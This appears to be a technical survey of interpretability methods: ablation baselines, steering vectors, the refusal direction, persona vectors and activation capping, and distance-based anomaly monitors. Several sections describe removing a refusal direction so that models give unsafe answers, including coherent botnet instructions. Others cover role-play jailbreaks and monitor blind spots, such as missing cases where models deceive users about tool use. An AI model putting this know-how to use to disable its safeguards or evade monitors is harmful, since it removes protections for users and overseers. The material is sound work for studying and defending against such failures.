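The same reasoning applies to safety research on chat models. A component might write the same strong signal on every harmful request, and later layers might use that signal to produce a refusal. If a researcher replaces the component's output with its average over harmful requests, the signal stays in place and the component seems to play no part in refusal. An average over harmless requests would remove the signal. An average over web pages would also remove it, along with anything the component writes because the text is a conversation, and that second loss could be why the model stops refusing.

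The choice of replacement value also affects the score of a fixed circuit. The original IOI study used mean ablation and reported that its circuit preserved 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name over the other one. Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores with resampling, and much higher scores when they cut individual connections instead of whole components. When they also followed the token positions in the original circuit, the median was well above 100%. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean, so part of the variation came from estimating the mean with too little data.

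### When the choice matters

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) cuts GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for one task, such as predicting the third letter of an acronym. Zero ablation, which corresponds to deleting a component outright, could remove only about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation, which leaves a constant in the component's place, removed 33%, leaving two attention heads and all the MLPs, with 100% accuracy on held-out prompts. For this task, most heads apparently contributed little beyond their average output.

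The choice of replacement value can also change how many parts seem responsible for a behaviour. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 small by cutting connections. They trained one program to choose the cuts with zero ablation and another to choose them with mean ablation. Zero ablation needed 12 cuts and mean ablation needed 84 to get broadly similar results, although the two runs also weighted toxicity slightly differently.

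Zero is not always the harshest replacement value. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) zeroed all but eight of about 46,000 small components at one token position in a GPT-2-sized model and still got the model's original prediction. Random sets of eight never worked in 115 attempts. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a more worrying case in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For several languages, a comparison set of attention heads preserved accuracy better than the supposed circuit when all other heads were set to zero, yet removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. One explanation is that zeroing the other heads removed interference, so a high score can be partly due to the removal itself rather than to the heads that were kept.

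Mean ablation can be too lenient. If a component is irrelevant, the model should tolerate any value the component normally takes, not just the average. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation but acknowledges that this is a weaker test. In early experiments, its circuits did much worse on a test that used values drawn from pretraining text.

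Some findings are the same whatever the replacement. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that continues the pattern after seeing addition examples in which every answer is one too high. Removing certain heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean from normal sums or a value specific to each prompt. Other findings vary less with the replacement when the experiment is better designed. When some heads are removed, backup heads can perform the same function, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways of finding these backups. Removing one head at a time gave scores from 0.60 with zero to 0.75 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which removes heads in combination, scored 0.94 to 0.97 across the four replacements tested.

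### Do findings about consistency and specificity survive?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a task's circuit is consistent from prompt to prompt and specific to that task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification (IOI) and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was the set of units selected for at least half the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, and once with individual neurons inside the MLPs.

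Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 89% of the circuit for a single prompt, compared with only 4% for neurons. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani compared the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with the average loss when they removed another task's circuit. They used zero ablation for the main results and then repeated the tests with mean ablation:

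| Units and attribution method | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

(EAP-IG and RelP are two ways of estimating, without a separate run for each unit, how much each one matters.)

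The conclusion about specificity holds under both replacements. Removing the heads and MLPs in one task's circuit harms other tasks almost as much as that task, while removing the neurons in its circuit mainly harms that task. In the two Llama models, however, the RelP neuron circuits seemed less important under mean ablation. Removing them still did more damage than removing random neurons, but the difference fell from 48% and 49% of the original accuracy to 39% and 36%.

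Changing the replacement value couldn't have changed the consistency result, because Li and Subramani calculated it from the attribution scores without removing anything. Both attribution methods use an altered version of the prompt as their reference. They multiply a gradient by the difference between a unit's activations on the two prompts, so a unit with an activation of 10 on both gets a score of zero. The check therefore applies only to how the circuits were tested, not to how they were chosen. The mean also came from altered prompts for the same task, so it preserves whatever those prompts have in common. Two of the models were tuned to follow instructions, but none of the tasks involved long answers or several steps, so the result may not hold in conversations.

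*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), as part of its method, keeps a set of attention heads fixed and measures how much the reported effect changes under removal and two kinds of patching. It does not assume that one circuit is right for every replacement.

### Quality scores with a reference inside

Scores for how well an explanation works also need a zero point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit's faithfulness as

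(circuit's result − fully ablated model's result) / (full model's result − fully ablated model's result)

In the fully ablated model, every unit is set to its mean value over a dataset. The choice of dataset therefore affects a circuit's score in two ways. It determines the values that replace everything outside the circuit, and it determines the fully ablated model's performance, which counts as 0%.

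Loss recovered is a similar score for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a learned dictionary. A researcher puts the rebuilt activations into the model and measures the loss, meaning how badly the model now predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with rebuilt activations) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) both use zero ablation for the ablated loss, as does the more recent *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). To see how much this matters, suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the loss with rebuilt activations is 3.4:

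| Reference | Ablated loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 13 | (13 − 3.4) / (13 − 3.0) | 96% |
| Mean | 5 | (5 − 3.4) / (5 − 3.0) | 80% |

The autoencoder adds 0.4 to the loss in both rows. A high ablated loss also makes autoencoders harder to tell apart. Halving the added loss to 0.2 raises the score from 96% to 98% with zero as the reference, but from 80% to 90% with the mean. Worse, an autoencoder that output the mean activation for every input would have a loss of 5 and would score 80% with zero as the reference.

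*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives a zero-based score of 98.2% for an autoencoder with 16 million latents, but only in a footnote. The main text instead reports how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss. This measure avoids ablation, but it depends on the language models used for comparison.

Explained variance measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, without running the rest of the model:

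explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

*ProtSAE* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to models of proteins, uses this fraction as its normalised error. An autoencoder that always outputs the mean scores 0%, so reproducing a constant does not raise the score. For example, if a component outputs 9, 10 and 11 on three inputs, an autoencoder that always outputs 10 scores 0%. It would score 99.3% if the denominator were the average squared distance from zero.

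The score still depends on the text used to calculate it. In the earlier example of projections onto one direction, the variance was 0.25 on pretraining text and 1.0 on chat. If an autoencoder has an average squared error of 0.2 on both, it explains 20% of the variance on pretraining text and 80% on chat. On an equal mixture of the two, the variance is 1.625 and the autoencoder explains 88%. The score is highest on the mixture because the two kinds of text have different means, and reproducing that difference counts as explaining variance.

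## Mean-difference directions for steering

Instead of replacing a whole component, researchers can change a model's activations along a single direction. They usually find the direction by running the model on two sets of examples and subtracting one average activation from the other:

v = mean(positive set) − mean(negative set)

A mean-difference direction, v, is a model's mean activation on positive examples, which show some concept or behaviour, minus its mean activation on negative examples, which lack it. Researchers call v a steering vector when they add it to the model's activations to change the model's behaviour. The negative set is the reference distribution, and it shapes v as much as the positive set does.

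### What cancels and what remains

Suppose every activation is the sum of an offset shared by all text, some amount of the concept, some amount of format, and noise from the individual example. Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's removes the offset and anything else that is equally strong on average in both sets. Every other average difference stays in v, including any the researcher didn't want.

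Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first for harmfulness and the second for chat format, and harmful chat requests average (2, 3). If the negatives are harmless sentences from web pages, which average (0, 0), the mean difference v is (2, 3), and its format component is larger than its harmfulness component. If the negatives are harmless chat requests, which average (0, 3), the format cancels and v is (2, 0). The cosine similarity between these two directions is 4/(2√13), or about 0.55, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

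The choice matters a great deal if someone uses v to measure harmfulness. These are the projections onto each direction, scaled to length one:

| Text | Web-page negatives | Harmless-chat negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chat (0, 3) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Harmful web page (2, 0) | 1.1 | 2 |
| Harmful chat (2, 3) | 3.6 | 2 |

With web-page negatives, a harmless chat scores more than twice as high as a harmful web page. The choice of negatives may matter much less for steering. Adding either version of v to a harmless chat raises its harmfulness by 2, and the chat-format component that web-page negatives add to v may have no effect on a text that is already a chat. So a vector can steer well even if it measures harmfulness poorly.

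Collecting more negatives doesn't fix the problem. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, with a fixed positive set and N random negatives, the total variance of v is the total variance of the negatives divided by N. Four times as many web pages would halve the typical sampling error, but the 3 units of format would remain.

### The refusal direction

The standard case is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). For each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. The harmful instructions came from four safety datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

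Arditi and colleagues computed a mean difference at every layer for each template token after the instruction, although people often describe the refusal direction as a difference at only the last token of the prompt. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose a vector that stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model little. Because both sets of prompts used the same template and they compared the same position in each, the template's constant contribution cancelled.

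If r is the chosen vector and r̂ is the same vector scaled to length one, the two interventions on an activation x are:

add: x′ = x + r

remove: x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

They added r at one layer in some experiments and removed it at every layer in others, always at all token positions. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. With r removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

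Even with matched templates, the harmful prompts were both harmful and likely to be refused, so subtracting the means can't separate the two properties. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that separated them by finding a harmfulness direction at the instruction's own tokens and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) changed the positive set instead, replacing the harmful prompts with ones that only sound harmful, and got a direction for mistaken refusals. Removing the part of this direction that didn't overlap with the ordinary refusal direction reduced mistaken refusals without making the model less safe.

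In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) varied the positive set more widely. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts as negatives, so the differences among those ten came from the positives. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6.

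Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each one raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on prompts the model should refuse and 93–100% on prompts it should answer. Rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues saw a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction.

Removing the directions was a harder test. Joad and colleagues used a mixed pool of prompts that Gemma normally refused. Removing any one category's direction reversed at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 81%. In Qwen 7B, the best single-category direction reversed 74% and the combined direction 87%. A positive set containing only one kind of refusal can therefore be enough to make a model refuse without being enough to stop it refusing in general.

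### General text as the negative set

Some concepts have no obvious opposite. For example, in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) wanted to steer stories towards fantasy, but it isn't clear what a set of anti-fantasy stories would contain. They instead subtracted the average activation on general text from the average on the target text, which they call mean-centring. The general text was 200 short web texts from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

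The average over the fantasy stories alone is a poor steering vector because it is mostly the offset shared by all text. Jorgensen and colleagues listed the tokens that best matched each genre's average in GPT-2 XL. Without centring, fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the lists began with "enchanted" for fantasy, "humankind" for science fiction and "exhilar", a fragment of "exhilarating", for sports.

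Centring also improved vectors that make a model perform a simple task, such as naming a country's capital. At the best layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Centring didn't improve accuracy at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict where it would help.

Subtracting the average over general text removes the common offset but not the difference between web pages and the target set. GPT-3.5 wrote all the stories, each at most ten lines long, so the fantasy vector could also represent short machine-written fiction. There are signs of this in the word lists. At an early layer, the tokens furthest from the fantasy vector included "Advertisement", "Reply" and "News", which have more to do with web pages than with the opposite of fantasy. Subtracting the average over stories of many genres would probably isolate fantasy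 better. Similarly, a vector computed from chats minus web text would contain the chat format, as (2, 3) does in the example.

### Removing a direction: zero or an average?

Arditi and colleagues remove a direction by setting the activation's component along r̂ to zero. This is zero ablation of a single direction, and as with zero ablation of a whole component, zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. This can happen because the offset cancels when researchers compute r but remains in each activation x they edit.

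Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero has no special claim to mean "no refusal". (An affine function is a linear function plus a constant.) They set the component to its average over a reference set instead. If m is the average activation on harmless prompts, the two versions are:

to zero: x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

to the reference average: x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂ + (r̂·m) r̂

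Suppose the component averages 5 on harmless prompts and 9 on harmful ones. The first formula sets it to 0 on every prompt, which is farther from the harmless average than 9 is. The second sets it to 5. Marshall and colleagues also add αr, where α is a number they choose. Since r has a length of 4, α = 0 gives the harmless average of 5 and α = 1 gives the harmful average of 9 on every prompt. Simply adding r raises the component by 4 from its original value on each prompt.

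They tested this on ten models, using harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. In Llama 3 8B, α controlled refusal much more consistently across the two kinds of prompt than adding r alone did. The most striking difference was in a recurrent network, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Asked to create a botnet, the model produced a jumble of numbers and word fragments when they set the component to zero, and coherent instructions when they set it to the harmless average.

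Zeroing worked in the 13 transformers Arditi and colleagues tested, so an average isn't always necessary. Using an average didn't fully solve the problem either, since Llama 3 8B responded most consistently at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, somewhat beyond the two averages. Early trials of a more complex removal method, which also corrects for covariance, brought no improvement and often made things worse. One possible reason for the imperfect control is that Marshall and colleagues measured the averages at the last token of the prompt but applied the edit at every token, where the usual values may be quite different.

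### Does a steering vector work on other prompts?

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) is the main early study of this question. It used two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits and behaviours such as sycophancy. For each question, the researchers recorded the activations at the two answer letters, "A" and "B", and subtracted the activation for the answer that went against the trait from the activation for the answer that showed it. They averaged these differences to get the steering vector. The two activations in each pair were closely matched because they came from the same question, and the researchers randomised which letter stood for the trait.

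They then added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait. The slope of a line fitted to the seven results is the *steerability*. It is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

Steerability varied widely between questions about the same trait. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite effect on almost half the questions. Part of the variation depended on which answer showed the trait ("A" or "B", "Yes" or "No"), even though the training data was balanced. Balancing keeps the letter or word out of the average difference, but doesn't make the model respond equally to the vector regardless of which answer shows the trait.

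For the out-of-distribution tests, Tan and colleagues added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions were generally easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. These correlations compare only the order of the datasets, and the steering effect was weaker on average with the instructions. Vectors also carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings, which is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

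Datasets that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other, with correlations of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the altered ones. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. But each dataset combines a trait with a particular set of questions, so the result can't show whether the trait or the questions made steering difficult. The study also covered only two models, and adding an instruction to a multiple-choice question is a small change compared with moving to open conversation.

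In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) investigated why steering is unreliable, using Llama-2-7B and 36 similar datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. An average can hide disagreement between pairs. If half the pairs differ by 3 along some direction and the other half by −1, the average is 1, which describes neither half. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

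More recent studies also find that how researchers build a vector can matter less than which questions they apply it to. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models, steering increased the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on one question set, MMLU, but by only 10 and 6 points on two others. Vectors built from a different question set or type of hint worked about as well as vectors built from the one under test. Four ways of building the vector, two using mean differences and two using gradient descent, gave increases of 24 to 28 points on MMLU. Steering had little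 consistent effect on the two smaller models, so the evidence for transfer comes mainly from one model.

On simple tasks, a task vector built with one prompt template can work almost as well with another. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested this in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy at producing antonyms was 73.8% with the original template and averaged 74.4% with a different one. The largest drop was 17.6 points, for translating English into Spanish. These figures cover only tasks where the vector already worked on its own template.

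*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added a perpendicular component to steering vectors and found mostly small differences in the output, including on new topics and genres. Behaviour alone therefore can't identify a unique vector. It also can't show that the negative set was well chosen, because a vector that partly encodes formatting may steer as well as one that doesn't.

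### Persona vectors and their negative prompts

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as an automatic way to find directions for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A language model writes system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, some of which encourage the trait and some of which don't. The target model answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of answers. Researchers use the vector to monitor the trait as well as to steer it.

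Two papers that follow this method use different negative prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses one that only tells the model to be helpful, so the sycophancy vector runs from ordinary answers to sycophantic ones. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses one that asks for the opposite of the trait. A sycophancy vector built that way would run from bluntness to sycophancy, with ordinary answers in between. If someone set an alarm at the midpoint of each vector, the two alarms would have different thresholds, and ordinary answers might set off the second.

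Other choices seem to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors worked about equally well whichever language model wrote the contrasting prompts. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits, and matched the sentences in each pair for length, topic and grammatical structure to keep unrelated differences out of the vector.

The method also depends on the target model showing the trait when asked. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) built vectors for 53 traits and found that in some models the usual contrast wasn't enough to recover the "evil" direction. This is likely because these models refuse to play an evil character, so the positive set contains refusals instead of evil answers.

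### The Assistant Axis and its limits

Chat models normally answer as a helpful AI assistant but can also play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in activation space that separates the assistant from these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model 240 questions under system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and kept the answers in which it fully played the role. They also collected default answers to the same questions, with a neutral system prompt or none. To compute the Assistant Axis, they averaged the activations for each role, took the mean of those averages, and subtracted it from the average activation on the default answers.

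Because the questions were the same, their topics largely cancelled. The list of roles still matters, since it defines what "not the Assistant" means. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* rebuilt the English axis in Qwen from 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 questions. Using this smaller random sample of roles made almost no difference: the rebuilt axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as between two repeat runs. A persona vector that used only five roles, all from the far end of the axis, pointed in a noticeably different direction, with a cosine of 0.831.

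Lu and colleagues used the axis to keep models from drifting out of character. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for the projection onto the axis. If *a* is the axis scaled to length one, an activation *h* becomes:

h′ = h − a × min(h·a − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 6, nothing changes.

The minimum also depends on a reference distribution. Lu and colleagues ran each model as the default Assistant and in alternative identities, collected 912,000 responses, and set the minimum, τ, at the 25th percentile of the responses' projections. A sample with a different proportion of role-play would give a different minimum, even if the model's ordinary answers stayed the same. Lu and colleagues note that the 25th percentile was close to the average for default Assistant answers. If default answers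 spread evenly around that average, about half would fall below the minimum, so capping would also alter many ordinary answers.

Capping reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering performance on four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the percentile and the layers, so the reduction is probably somewhat overstated. Capping also prevented harmful replies when they replayed several longer conversations.

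It's less clear how often capping would intervene in ordinary use. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or AI consciousness. The user's latest message largely predicted the reply's projection onto the axis. A low projection can therefore reflect either the subject of the conversation or a problem with the model's behaviour. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved the model about equally far from the Assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

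### The same axis in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* repeated their procedure in Qwen3-32B with prompts translated into 30 more languages. The cosine between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low value for Swahili, because two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one, although Chinese, at 0.621, was an exception. Translation may account for some of the differences, because a language model translated the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

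The minimum value transferred to other languages less well than the direction did. The model's average default answer lay above the English minimum in English but below it in the other 30 languages. Capping in those languages would therefore change the model's ordinary behaviour as well as any drift, and the change would usually be largest in languages with the least text on the web.

Using each language's own axis instead of the English axis had only a small effect on steering. The paper tested a role-play jailbreak in nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear help with harmful requests 51% of the time, and strong steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 23%. Steering away from the Assistant produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help with the own-language axis than with the English axis. For steering towards the Assistant, the own-language axis was significantly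 better at only one strength, by 1.8 points.

Measuring transfer between languages also requires a baseline, since an unsteered model already behaves differently in each language. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) therefore compares steered and unsteered behaviour within each language before comparing languages. It averages the effect of steering over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish and divides this by the effect in English, so a score of 1 means the average effect in those languages equals the effect in English. All four languages are well represented on the web, so a high score wouldn't show that the vector also works in less represented languages such as Swahili.

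## Means and covariances as measuring scales

Computing a mean-difference direction takes only two averages. Judging whether an activation is unusual, or whether two directions are more alike than expected by chance, also requires an estimate of how much activations normally vary. Tools usually base this on the mean μ and covariance Σ of a reference sample, which together set the scale for their measurements.

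### Centring, standardising and whitening

Researchers often rescale activations before comparing them. There are three common ways to do this:

| Rescaling | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtract μ | Leaves distances alone, but measures angles from the mean instead of from zero |
| Standardising | Centre, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Gives each coordinate a variance of 1, which changes distances and angles |
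| Whitening | Centre, then multiply by Σ^(−1/2) | Gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes correlations, which changes distances and angles |

The activations (11, 1) and (11, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they look nearly identical. If the mean is (10, 0), centring turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The distance between them is 2 either way. The high cosine came from the offset that all the activations share.

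Standardising can change a cosine just as much. If the coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, the centred activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine also falls from 0.98 to 0.

Whitening gives a different result from standardising when coordinates are correlated. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Standardising leaves the offsets (1, 1) and (1, −1) with the same length, 1.41. Whitening shrinks (1, 1) to 1.03 and stretches (1, −1) to 4.47, because the second offset breaks the usual pattern.

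Whitening most stretches the directions that varied least in the sample, and a small sample can easily make a variance look smaller than it is. If a direction has no measured variance, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so software either ignores that direction or adds a small constant to the variances.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance of an activation x from a reference sample is

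d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from the mean after whitening. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated and have reference variances of 100 and 1. An offset of (5, 0) from the mean then scores 5/10 = 0.5, while an offset of (0, 5) scores 5/1 = 5, although the ordinary distance is 5 for both. A reference sample with variances of 1 and 100 would reverse the two scores.

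Designers of monitors use this distance to flag activations unlike a trusted sample, so they don't need examples of what might go wrong. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simpler version, which ignores correlations, to the change in the residual stream from each layer to the next. Its rationale is that some coordinates of this change hardly vary on clean inputs, so an input that triggers misbehaviour stands out most in those coordinates. A harmless input of a kind missing from the clean sample could stand out there too.

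### When the trusted sample differs from use

People can often check a model's answers only on easy questions, so *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used easy questions as the reference and tested its detector on hard ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended this approach by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detector's reference was easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They tested whether it could distinguish Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with names that were not in the reference.

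The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. It did very well on most arithmetic tasks but was close to chance on some other tasks, such as judging sentiment.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The detector averaged 0.464 on SciQ for Mistral, slightly worse than chance. But it averaged 0.867 on a task about city populations, where the correct answers flipped just as completely. A large shift between the trusted sample and the test data therefore doesn't always ruin detection, and it's hard to predict when it will.

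In the original dataset, every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. On every task except modular addition, adding more names failed to improve detection and often made it much worse.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined Mahalanobis distance with a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. The reference was the guard model's activations on the safe conversations in its training set. They set the alarm to flag 1% of similar safe conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure absent from training. Average recall, the share of failures caught, rose from 38.8% with the guard model alone to 44.8% with both. On jailbreaks, most of the gain came from the distance score,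 which raised recall from 46% to 65%. The combination still caught under 10% of cases where the model deceived users about its use of tools.

Feng and colleagues also translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, while the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference reduced the combined monitor's rate to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%.

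An invented example shows how 20 conversations can have such a large effect. Suppose 10,000 English conversations have a variance of only 0.01 along some direction, and Swahili ones lie 10 units from their mean. A Swahili conversation is then 100 standard deviations away. Adding 20 of them barely moves the mean but raises the variance to about 0.21, which cuts the distance to about 22 standard deviations. This fix needs few conversations, but a developer has to know which harmless ones are missing. Even after the fix, the false positive rate for Swahili was more than seven times the intended 1%.

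Distance can also rank cases backwards. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine features to describe how a small Qwen model's activations changed from layer to layer on each text, then measured the text's distance from a reference set of 200 to 250 normal texts. On one hate-speech dataset the AUROC was 0.444, so hateful texts tended to score as more normal than harmless ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so they did contain useful information.

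The reason is that a group's average squared distance from the reference has two parts:

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + the group's spread around its centre

With nine whitened features, normal texts have an average squared distance of about 9 from the normal mean, all of it from spread. If the hateful texts have a centre at a squared distance of 1 from that mean but a spread of only 6, their average is 7. As a group they differ from normal texts, but individual hateful texts are, on average, closer to the normal mean than normal texts are. Saghir found this more distant centre and tighter spread in the toxic and hateful texts.

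The reversal appeared again in new tests on toxic comments (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435), but it isn't a general rule. Spam and jailbreak prompts scored above chance. Of ten other evaluations, five were above chance and five were inconclusive. There is no simple correction either. Artificially giving both groups equal spread raised the hate-speech score to 0.545 but lowered the spam score from 0.742 to 0.636. Text length can also distort the results of these tests. Another detector's AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when Saghir compared only texts of similar length.

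### Covariances inside other tools

Several tools use a covariance matrix Σ to weight each direction. In an example that applies to three of them, two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. Multiplying the vector (1, 1) by Σ⁻¹ gives (0.01, 1), so the first coordinate gets little weight because its variance is so large.

Mass-mean probing, from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), classifies statements as true or false. The probe is trained on statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and scores an activation x by θᵀΣ⁻¹x. The vector θ points from the mean activation of false statements to the mean of true ones, and Σ is the covariance of the training activations around their own class means. With the numbers above, the probe would rely almost entirely on the second coordinate. The paper uses Σ only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements.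 For other datasets it uses θ alone, because the training covariance may not fit them.

The correction can help classification without giving a better direction for steering. Logistic regression, a standard way of training probes, also finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ under simplifying assumptions. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the plain mean difference from the statements about cities moved the model's judgments of false Spanish translations 77% of the way to its judgments of true ones, while the direction from logistic regression moved them only 13% of the way. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were closer, at 58% and 55%.

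LEACE removes a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the activations as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) gives the formula

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W whitens the centred activation, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from x. Suppose the concept's mean difference is (1, 1) and an activation lies (10, 0) from the mean. Removing its component along (1, 1) would leave (5, −5). LEACE leaves about (9.9, −0.1), because 10 units in the first coordinate is only one standard deviation and so is weak evidence about the concept. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods agree if the mean is zero and the activations are already white (Σ is the identity matrix).

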